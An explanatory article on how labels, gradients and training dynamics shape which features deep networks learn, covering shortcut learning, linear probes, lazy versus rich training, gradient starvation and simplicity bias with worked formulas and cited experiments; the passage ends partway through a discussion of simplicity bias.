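# How labels, inputs and metrics shape what deep networks learn and ignore

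## Learned features and the targets that shape them

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a deep neural network, a program with many layers, learns from examples to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the name of an animal. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The first list is the input, which for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels means about 150,000 brightness values. The last is a list of scores, one for each possible category. Large networks have many millions of weights, which start out random and which training then adjusts.

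Training of this kind requires labels. A label is the answer that goes with a training example and that the network has to reproduce: the word "Samoyed", say, beside a photograph of a fluffy white dog. The network computes its scores for the photograph, and a formula, the loss, condenses scores and label into a single number, low when "Samoyed" scores well above the other categories and high when it does not. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and moves each weight the other way:

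w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. In practice, the computer averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats this with new batches until the average loss stops falling. Researchers then measure the network's accuracy on a test set of labelled examples not used in training.

The label enters this procedure only through the loss, and it carries little information. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) points out that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits on average. For a thousand categories that is about ten bits, while the photograph contains 150,000 numbers. The label identifies the correct name but doesn't specify which property of the photograph made it correct.

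### From hand-built to learned features

For decades engineers designed features by hand. A feature is any property of the input, such as colour or shape, that a system may represent or use. One common method, the histogram of oriented gradients, divided an image into small cells and counted the directions in which brightness changed within each. A simple classifier, the only part of the system that was learned, then computed a weighted sum of the resulting numbers and compared it with a threshold.

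Learned features replaced hand-built ones in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes an early winning entry from a team at NEC that relied on hand-built descriptions of local edges and textures, and the 2012 winner, a deep network with 60 million parameters that worked directly from the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The contest counted an answer as wrong when the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. The winner's error rate by this measure was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

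Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit the 2012 result to the efficient use of graphics processors and to the work of Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators, who had collected more than a million labelled images. The network learned its features from those images, but people still chose the thousand possible labels and decided which images each one applied to.

### The Samoyed and the white wolf

In their influential 2015 review of deep learning, the same three researchers wrote that each layer describes the input a little more abstractly than the layer before. The first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the second to arrangements of edges, the third perhaps to parts of familiar objects, and later layers to whole objects. In classification tasks, the higher layers amplify the aspects of the input that distinguish the classes and suppress irrelevant variation.

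In the review's example, photographs of two Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may look nearly identical. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values cannot group the two dogs together and keep the wolf separate. It needs a representation that is both selective, responding to the small differences between dog and wolf, and invariant, staying the same when the animal turns round or the light changes. The review calls this the selectivity–invariance dilemma and proposes depth as the solution. A network of perhaps 5 to 20 non-linear layers can be sensitive to minute details but insensitive to large irrelevant variations, such as those in background, pose, lighting and surrounding objects.

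The labels make pose irrelevant here. If the same photographs were labeled "standing" and "lying down", the network would need to amplify pose and ignore breed. If dog and wolf were both labeled "white canine", training would no longer reward the network for preserving the details that separate them. Whoever chooses the labels therefore also chooses what the network may discard, usually without thinking of it that way.

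Background is a harder case because it can affect training even when the labels are correct. The loss falls whenever the network learns a feature that predicts the label in the training data, whether or not the designers consider that feature relevant. If most of the wolves in a collection stand in snow and most of the Samoyeds on lawns, snow helps tell them apart, and the review's own principle implies that training will amplify it. That principle is consistent with the expected insensitivity to background only if the background does not predict the label.

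### Snow in the background

In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The husky and wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is weaker evidence about deep learning than its fame suggests. They picked the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They wanted a bad classifier to test whether people would notice the fault. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier at first, but only 3 did after seeing which parts of the image had driven its answers. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The classifier was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of fixed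 features taken from an early layer of Inception, a network that Google had already trained, so no deep network learned features in the experiment. The experiment shows that a learner will use a background that predicts the label perfectly, but not how often this happens with photographs that weren't selected for the purpose.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues took ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, cut out the main object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. The new background came from the object's own class in one version and from a randomly chosen class in the other. Both versions had the same cut-and-paste artefacts, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of what the background depicts. Across five networks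 with ordinary ImageNet training, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds. For ResNet-50, it fell from 82.3% to 76.3%. The expectation of 2015 holds up in part, since the networks still recognised most objects against random backgrounds, and more accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds less. But when Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object, for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a network assign the image to the background's class.

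Newer networks that learn from captions rather than from a fixed list of categories still show this dependence. CLIP, the best known of them, learns to match photographs with the text that accompanies them. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to move objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 new settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, though some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) reported results on Waterbirds, a test that combines land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. CLIP was right 74.5% of the time overall and 51.3% of the time on the combination it handled worst, which is close to chance. SigLIP 2, a more recent network of the same type, did no better.

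Backgrounds cause only some errors, though. Agarwal and colleagues traced which image regions drove CLIP's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that the background accounted for only 9.1% of them. Confusion between similar-looking categories, such as Samoyeds and wolves, accounted for 46.6%.

### Stars and moons

A network can depend on the background and still do very well on its test set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing on pictures without it. It had learned to use location, which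 matched shape perfectly in the training pictures.

The two tests in this experiment differ in kind. An in-distribution test uses examples drawn in the same way as the training data, which is what researchers get when they split one collection at random. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training data systematically. With the two tests in hand, Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules, meaning all the ways of getting from an input to an answer, into four sets, each inside the one before:

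all rules ⊃ training solutions ⊃ in-distribution solutions ⊃ intended solution

The set of all rules includes useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which fails because moons have white pixels too. Training solutions classify the training pictures correctly, but some only fit the quirks of those pictures and fail on any others. In-distribution solutions also pass an in-distribution test. At least three rules do so for stars and moons: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. Only the intended solution, judging by shape, still works when location and size vary freely. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution one.

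More careful labelling would not have helped here, because shape and location give the same label for every training picture. The data therefore didn't favour either feature, and the network's design determined which one it learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton acknowledged in 2021 that the central assumption of the in-distribution test is unrealistic outside the laboratory, and that the best systems of the day tended to perform worse once deployed.

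A core feature is one that the designers intend the network to use, like shape in the example. A shortcut feature, like location, predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use: a feature that fails when the distribution shifts, one whose link with the label is not causal, and one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The paper defines a core feature as one whose value two inputs share exactly when they share the correct label. In the star-and-moon training pictures alone, location (one diagonal or the other) meets this condition as well as shape does. Ruling location out requires a wider collection that includes stars in the moons' corners, and somebody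 has to decide that such pictures belong to the task.

### Representing a feature and using it

All the tests so far concern outputs. If a network answers by location, its outputs could be the same whether it still computes shape internally without using it or has lost shape information altogether. To distinguish these cases, researchers examine the network's representation, the pattern of activity that an input produces in its internal layers.

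Their usual instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare to a thermometer. They freeze a trained network, record the activity h at one layer for many inputs, and train a separate classifier on the recordings:

prediction = softmax(W·h + b)

W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. The probe never changes the network. A feature's decodability at a layer is the probe's accuracy on that feature. In ResNet-50, probes for the 1,000 ImageNet categories were wrong on 99% of images when they read the raw pixels and on 31% at the last block of layers, with an almost unbroken decline in between. No layer can add information about the photograph that the layer before it lacked, but the layers rearrange the information until a weighted sum can extract it. Decodability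 therefore measures how easily a feature can be read, and a feature with low decodability may still be present.

A probe can be trained to predict features other than the network's training label, so probes can test the review's account of amplification and suppression. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained networks to name one of the three, and probed for all of them. The labelled feature became easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. The other two were only partly suppressed: they became harder to decode but stayed above the chance level of one in seven. Training can also suppress the core feature, which the network should rely on. In experiments with skewed training data, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts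 in Deep Networks* (2025) attributes the encoding of the shortcut feature mostly to shallow layers and the forgetting of the core feature mostly to deep ones.

Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is available in a representation from information that later computation uses. They draw a parallel with human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. To establish that a network uses the information, researchers need to remove or alter it inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected.

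A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the network may encode the information in different terms from those the probe tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The first linear probes, for whether a square held a black or a white piece, were only 62 to 75% accurate. Later probes, for whether it held "my piece" or "your piece", were 99% accurate.

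The husky classifier took its features from such an early layer of Inception that the animal's colour was very probably still easy to read from them, but the regression gave colour too little weight. A second regression on the same features could have weighted them differently if its training photographs had included huskies in the snow and wolves on grass. Such retraining could not have recovered the colour if it had been missing from the features.

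## How the training error strengthens some features and weakens others

In the husky experiment, the features stayed fixed and training only set the weight of each one. A deep network has to learn the features and their weights together, and training adjusts both based on the difference between the label and the network's current output.

### From the error to the weights

Take a network that answers a yes-or-no question, with the label y equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its last layer adds up the activities h₁, h₂, … of the hidden units, the individual numbers that the layer before it computes, and turns the sum z into a probability p:

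z = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer:

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The derivative of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The chain rule multiplies them, p(1 − p) cancels, and p − y remains. Training moves each weight against the gradient, so the push on the weight vⱼ is

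push on vⱼ = (y − p) · hⱼ

The same reasoning gives the push on a weight one layer further down. A hidden unit forms its own weighted sum aⱼ of the inputs xᵢ, with weights wⱼᵢ, and passes it through a non-linear function φ to give hⱼ. A small change in wⱼᵢ alters aⱼ in proportion to xᵢ, which alters hⱼ in proportion to the slope φ′(aⱼ), which alters z in proportion to the outgoing weight vⱼ. Therefore

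push on wⱼᵢ = (y − p) · vⱼ · φ′(aⱼ) · xᵢ

Each additional layer multiplies the product by another slope and another set of weights, but the error y − p is always a factor. The label's meaning affects the network only by determining which examples have a positive error and which have a negative one.

Training averages these pushes over many examples. Suppose a feature f has an average value of zero and its values are unrelated to the remaining error. Then the average of (y − p) · f is the average error times the average of f, which is zero. Individual photographs still push the feature's weight up or down, but the pushes have no consistent direction and cancel. (For a weight inside the network, the cancellation is exact only if the feature is also unrelated to the unit's slope.)

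### Two features and one label

Suppose that a collection of photographs varies in two independent ways. Breed is +1 for a Samoyed and −1 for a wolf, pose is +1 for standing and −1 for lying down, and the four combinations are equally common. A classifier receives both numbers directly, with one weight for each, and both weights start at zero. Its first answer is then p = 0.5 for every photograph. If the label is 1 for Samoyeds and 0 for wolves, the first step looks like this:

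| Breed | Pose | Label | Error (y − p) | Push on breed weight | Push on pose weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | | | 0 | **0.5** | **0** |

If the label is instead 1 for standing and 0 for lying down, the two right-hand columns swap. The average push is now 0.5 on pose and 0 on breed, although the photographs are the same.

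With the breed labels, the pose weight stays at zero throughout training because the error depends only on breed. The push on the breed weight shrinks as the answers improve, falling from 0.5 to about 0.12 by the time the weight reaches 2.

Real networks start from random weights, so features unrelated to the label influence the output from the beginning. If the pose weight starts at 1 and the breed weight at 0, the classifier gives standing animals too high a probability and lying ones too low. The error now varies with pose, and the average push on the pose weight is −0.23, towards zero. Training therefore weakens an irrelevant feature only to the extent that it distorts the output.

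A feature that merely accompanies the correct one also gets a push. If 90% of the wolves but only 10% of the Samoyeds stand in snow, the absence of snow matches the label 90% of the time. Its initial push is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, not far below that of breed itself.

### Why strong correlations come first

A network with a hidden layer cannot learn if all its weights start at zero, at least with the common non-linear functions that map zero to zero. The gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weights or activities of the other, so if these are all zero, the weights never change. Training can start from small random weights, but it is slow at first because how fast each layer's weights grow depends on how large the other's are.

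In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out this process exactly for deep linear networks, which have no non-linear function between layers. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it is useless for recognising animals, but its layers still multiply one another during training. Saxe and colleagues split the correlation between inputs and labels into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with the label pattern it predicts, and has a strength s. With the breed labels in the example above, breed has a positive strength and pose has a strength of zero.

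Let a be the weight that carries a mode into the hidden layer and b the weight that carries it out again. For a network trained on squared error, Saxe and colleagues obtained

τ · da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ · db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is training time and τ sets its scale. Here s − ab is the part of the correlation that the network has not yet learned, and it plays the role of the error. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

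τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate set by s, then rises steeply and levels off at s. This takes roughly τ/s times a logarithm that depends on how small the starting weights are, so a mode that is twice as strong needs about half the time. For example, if two modes of strength 2 and 1 both start at u = 0.001, the stronger one is half learned at t = 1.9τ, when the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final value. A mode of strength zero stays near zero.

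The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights chosen so that the modes do not interfere with each other. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights, the learning curves still stayed close to the solution, as did those of a non-linear network on the same task. They warned that the match with non-linear networks probably depends on the problem.

### Lazy and rich training

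In this account the hidden layer changes as much as the output layer, but that does not always happen. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reproduces a demonstration in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. Two runs differ only in a constant that multiplies the output. When the constant is 0.1, the weights of the hidden units grow considerably and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When it is 30, they hardly move, even though the loss falls. A large multiplier lets tiny changes in the weights correct the output, so the error disappears before the hidden units change noticeably. Large starting weights can have the same effect.

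Researchers call training that barely changes the hidden representation lazy, and training that rebuilds it rich. A lazy network behaves like a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends on the input and the random starting weights, but not on the labels. Training then amounts to finding a weighted sum of features that existed before any label was used. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that lazy networks can still learn to judge whether two symbols are the same, but that they need more training data as training becomes lazier, because their hidden weights never develop the structure that represents sameness.

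The labels can therefore shape a network's representations, as opposed to its answers, only to the extent that training is rich. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a review, describes an experiment with images of trees that varied in leaf density and branch density. Leaf density determined the correct answer in one context, and branch density did in the other. The hidden layer of a lazily trained network kept the grid formed by the two densities much as it was in the input. A richly trained network compressed the density that was irrelevant in each context. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) describes the lazy solution as a random projection of the input and the rich one as a structured representation that favours relevant features.

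*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) mathematically analyzes networks with one hidden layer, trained on data whose labels vary along only some directions of the input. When the starting weights are very small (the rich regime), the first layer becomes nearly insensitive to the other directions. This compression does not occur when the starting weights are large (the lazy regime). Compression also makes the test error fall faster as training examples are added. By the paper's formulas, if the input has ten dimensions and the label depends on one of them, ten times as many examples reduce the test error by a factor of about 4.8 in the rich regime and 2.3 in the lazy regime.

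Most practical training lies between the lazy and rich extremes, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that "rich" covers many ways of changing a representation. The distinction still matters for large language models. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is close to lazy. If so, the labels used in fine-tuning may change a model's answers considerably while leaving most of its representations unchanged.

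### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, cited earlier on the partial suppression of unlabelled features, show how far labels reshape a network of ordinary size. Their main collection contained 100,000 pictures, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with each shape placed and rotated at random. Each network trained on 3,430 of these pictures to name a single feature, with seven possible answers. The test pictures always included something new in the other features, so a network trained on colour might have to name the colour of shapes absent from its training. A second collection, of 3,250 pictures, showed large letters built out of small copies of another letter, with the large letter counted as shape and the small one as texture.

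Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear probes to the upper layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, before and after training.

The untrained networks, despite their random weights, preserved much of the information in a picture in a form that a weighted sum could recover. Probes decoded all three features well above chance, colour best, then shape, then texture. They decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. On the letter pictures, probes identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time from that layer of AlexNet and about 25% of the time from ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

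Training strengthened the labelled feature and partly suppressed the others in both networks and on both collections. In AlexNet, the unlabelled features were easiest to decode at the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in each layer after it. The gradient formulas suggest why the suppression was only partial. Training weakens an unlabelled feature while that feature disturbs the output. Once later weights cancel the feature's effect, the error no longer varies with it, so training stops pushing earlier layers to remove what is left.

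In another set of experiments, two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every shape had its own colour, so a network could identify the class from either one. Hermann and Lampinen then fitted the probes on pictures in which shape and colour varied independently, so that they could measure each separately. After training on matched shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. After training on matched shape and texture, shape was more decodable than texture. ResNet-50 gave the same ranking, as did the untrained networks. At some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. As with the stars and moons, the labels gave neither feature an advantage, so the difference had to come from the network's starting point.

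In an intermediate case, one feature always predicted the label and a second agreed with it to a varying degree. The second feature was suppressed by a roughly constant amount until the agreement reached 90%, when it became slightly more decodable than in an untrained network. The shrinking error probably explains much of this. Training strengthens a partly reliable feature at first, but once the network has learned the fully reliable one, little error is left for the other to reduce.

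Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations by checking whether two networks treated the same pairs of pictures as similar. Networks trained to name different features resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other. Two networks trained on the same feature were more alike. The correlation between their patterns of similarity was 0.62 for shape but only 0.41 for texture, the hardest of the three features to decode before training. Training on the same label can therefore leave much of the representation undetermined when the feature is hard to extract.

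All these pictures were synthetic, with a few cleanly separated features, and the training sets were small. That made the comparisons possible, but it means the effects may differ in size on photographs.

### An easy feature against a reliable one

In their last experiment, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the pictures with lists of 32 zeros and ones and trained a five-layer network on 256 of them. Sixteen entries held an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other sixteen held a hard feature, whether two particular entries differed (XOR), which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%.

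When the easy feature was a poor guide, the network used the hard one. But at 80% it had already switched to relying more on the easy feature, even though the hard one would have given the right answer more often. The easy feature's greater availability (researchers' term for how easily a network can extract a feature) had made up for some of its lower reliability.

XOR is hard to learn because each of its two entries is 1 half the time whatever the label is. Neither entry alone correlates with the error, so in a network without hidden units, the gradient doesn't consistently push the weight on either entry up or down. Training can only strengthen a hidden unit that already combines the two entries, even if only slightly and by accident. Before training, the easy feature could be decoded with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, while the hard feature could not be decoded at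 all. Even in runs where the easy feature matched the label only 65% of the time, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it came to rely on the hard feature.

When the network did not use the hard feature, probes could not decode it reliably, and adding a hidden layer to the probe helped little. Probes could still decode the value of a single entry with about 80% accuracy, even for entries in the half of the list that did not predict the label. The network had kept much of the information about individual entries but had not combined it into the hard feature. In the photographs of dogs and wolves, the equivalent would be a network that preserves the edges of a muzzle but does not combine them into a shape that distinguishes the two animals.

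### The order in which features appear

Recent theory extends the strongest-first rule of Saxe and colleagues to non-linear networks. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, consider networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. They divide the hidden units into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to matter. The growth of a dormant unit depends on its utility:

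utility = average over the inputs of (the unit's output × the remaining error)

This is the same calculation as in the table of dogs and wolves, but applied to a feature that is still changing. A dormant unit first turns towards a direction of high utility, then grows at a rate that depends on that utility. When one unit becomes large enough to affect the output, the loss drops and the active units readjust. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of every unit that is still dormant. The loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them. In networks that learned to add whole numbers modulo a fixed number, the method correctly predicted the order in which periodic features appeared. The method has been proven to match gradient descent only for a restricted type of linear network.

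*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same two phases in linear networks: the directions settle first, while the output hardly changes, and the strengths then grow one mode after another. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) found such stages in convolutional and attention networks too, with each stage adding roughly one working unit to the solution. They use this to explain simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. In their analysis, the strengths of the correlations between inputs and labels separate the stages in networks whose hidden units are linear. The labels have a more limited role in a simplified attention network, where differences between the units' random starting weights separate the stages.

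Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) propose in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that each layer of a deep network selects the directions in the previous layer's representation that correlate most with the label, either directly or after squaring. Squaring lets a layer detect XOR. If the two entries are coded as +1 and −1, the square of their sum is 4 when they agree and 0 when they differ, so it correlates with the label although neither entry does. The next layer can then use the result as an ordinary feature.

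In this theory, a feature appears only when its correlation with the label exceeds the chance correlations in the training data. The chance level shrinks roughly as √(D/n), where n is the number of examples and D measures how many candidate directions remain. A network may therefore fail to learn a rare or weakly correlated distinction because there are too few examples, even if every label is right. Dandi and colleagues tested the prediction on small photographs labelled as animals or vehicles, and individual features emerged near the predicted numbers of examples. The theory describes an idealised case in which layers learn one after another from vanishingly small weights.

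The training method also affects how strongly a network learns features one by one. Simon and colleagues list small starting weights, greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights as factors that strengthen this order. Muon, an optimiser now common in the training of language models, can remove it. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, and Muon keeps the directions in the gradient but makes their strengths equal. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on the same images and labels, using either Muon or ordinary gradient descent on small batches. Each image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also revealed the answer. When the digit and the pixel later indicated different answers, networks trained by gradient descent mostly followed the digit, while those trained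 with Muon mostly followed the pixel.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that small batches restore much of the order in which features are learned. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. If the true gradient for a feature is small compared with the noise, Muon moves the feature the wrong way almost as often as the right way, and the steps nearly cancel. With a larger gradient, more of the steps go the right way, so stronger features are again learned faster on average. In their tests on vision and language models, smaller batches also produced representations with fewer effective dimensions. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low, can reverse the order of learning. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) found that in a simple linear classifier it amplifies the weaker features early in training and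 shifts towards the stronger ones later.

Evidence about the order in which full-scale language models learn features comes mostly from observation. In *Position*, a paper that calls for more study of how models develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite findings that language models represent syntax before meaning. They also cite work in which the overall loss fell smoothly while particular skills improved suddenly. Researchers could see these sudden gains only when they calculated the loss separately for different types of example.

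## Which feature is learned when several predict the label

Training strengthens features that correlate with the label, but often several features correlate with it equally well. In the star-and-moon pictures, location predicted the label as reliably as shape, and the network learned location. Which feature the network learns in such cases depends on which reduces the error sooner, because a feature can only grow while there is error left. How quickly a feature reduces the error depends partly on properties unrelated to the label's meaning, most obviously the feature's size.

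### A large feature and a small one

Suppose that the label y is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a Samoyed, and that a linear classifier receives two numbers for each photograph. The background gives the number 3y, because snow or lawn fills most of the picture. The muzzle gives the number y, because it takes up little of it. Both always match the label. The classifier's score is

z = w₁ · 3y + w₂ · y

and with the squared error ½(y − z)² the pushes on the weights are

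push on w₁ = 3y(y − z)  and  push on w₂ = y(y − z)

Training always changes w₁ three times as fast as w₂, so if both weights start at zero, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂. The score also multiplies each weight by the size of its feature, so the background contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ and the muzzle contributes w₂. The background therefore accounts for 90% of the score throughout training.

Training ends at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, where the error is zero. Weights of 0 and 1, which use only the muzzle, would fit the training photographs just as well and would also correctly classify a photograph of a wolf on a lawn. The trained classifier gives that photograph a score of −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and labels it "Samoyed".

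The muzzle's weight stays small because fitting the background removes most of the error. If training runs in very small steps, the error shrinks as e^(−10t), and the total update to w₂ is the area under that curve, 1/10. If the classifier received only the muzzle, its error would shrink as e^(−t), and the total update would be 1.

Size matters this much only because both features are always right. Suppose instead that each feature is y plus its own random noise with a variance of 1, and that the background value, noise included, is then tripled. The two features now err on different photographs, so the muzzle helps predict some of the error left by the background. Only one pair of weights, w₁ = 1/9 and w₂ = 1/3, minimises the average squared error, and it makes the two features contribute equally. The split starts at 90 to 10, as before, and ends at 50 to 50. Training a linear model to convergence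 therefore largely corrects for size, but slowly. The last part of the error to disappear takes about 13 times as long as the first, so stopping early preserves some of the background's advantage.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term gradient starvation for a similar effect of how often a feature appears. If every example of a class contains one feature and only some also contain another, the common feature reduces the error on all of them, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

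In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the training points. Neither longer training, another optimiser nor the usual methods against overfitting restored the curved boundary.

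Their formal definition applies to lazy training, where the features stay fixed. Each feature i has a strength sᵢ, and the trained network has a final response zᵢ* to it. Feature i starves feature j if

∂zⱼ* / ∂(sᵢ²) < 0

In words, making feature i stronger lowers the final response to feature j. The noise-free photographs fit this definition. If the background has size s, the muzzle's share of the score is 1/(s² + 1), which falls from 10% at s = 3 to about 1% at s = 10. Pezeshki and colleagues proved the inequality for the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, for a yes-or-no question with two features that differ in strength and occur together in some of the examples.

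As a remedy, they also proposed replacing the penalty on large weights, which training often includes, with a penalty on large outputs. They tested this by training a network to sort coloured handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Shape predicted the recorded label correctly 75% of the time. Colour did so 80 or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. The network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 68.4% with the output penalty. A network trained without colour reached 73.0%.

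The network trained with the penalty still used colour. On coloured images without a digit, it followed colour as often as the ordinary network but with less confidence, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. On photographs of faces, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, a version of the penalty raised the accuracy of hair-colour predictions for the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. In the digit experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty using the test conditions, as they did for the rival methods. The result shows that the penalty can change how much a network relies on each feature, but a designer who doesn't know about the shortcut would find it harder to tune.

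Starvation can also help when the strongest features are still reliable after deployment, because a network that never learns the weaker ones has fewer opportunities to overfit. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. Following the arrows is harmless in itself, but a network that does so makes no errors on the book's positions, so nothing in the training pushes it to learn chess.

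### Simple features and complex ones

Two features of the same size can differ in how much computation it takes to extract the label from them. Simplicity bias favours the one that takes less computation. Researchers define "simple" in several ways, and *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists five: the feature has few linear pieces, it varies slowly, a small network can learn it, a probe can decode it before training, or a short program can compute it. Paren expects these definitions to agree in most practical cases.

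*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, and a feature along which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

Shah and colleagues' best-known experiment uses pairs of images, with a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. In one class a zero always appears above a car, and in the other a one always appears above a truck. They trained four convolutional networks on 50,000 such pairs, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing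 the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing the vehicles left accuracy unchanged and the distribution of the networks' scores essentially the same. Yet the vehicles alone were nearly enough to predict the class, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs without digits.

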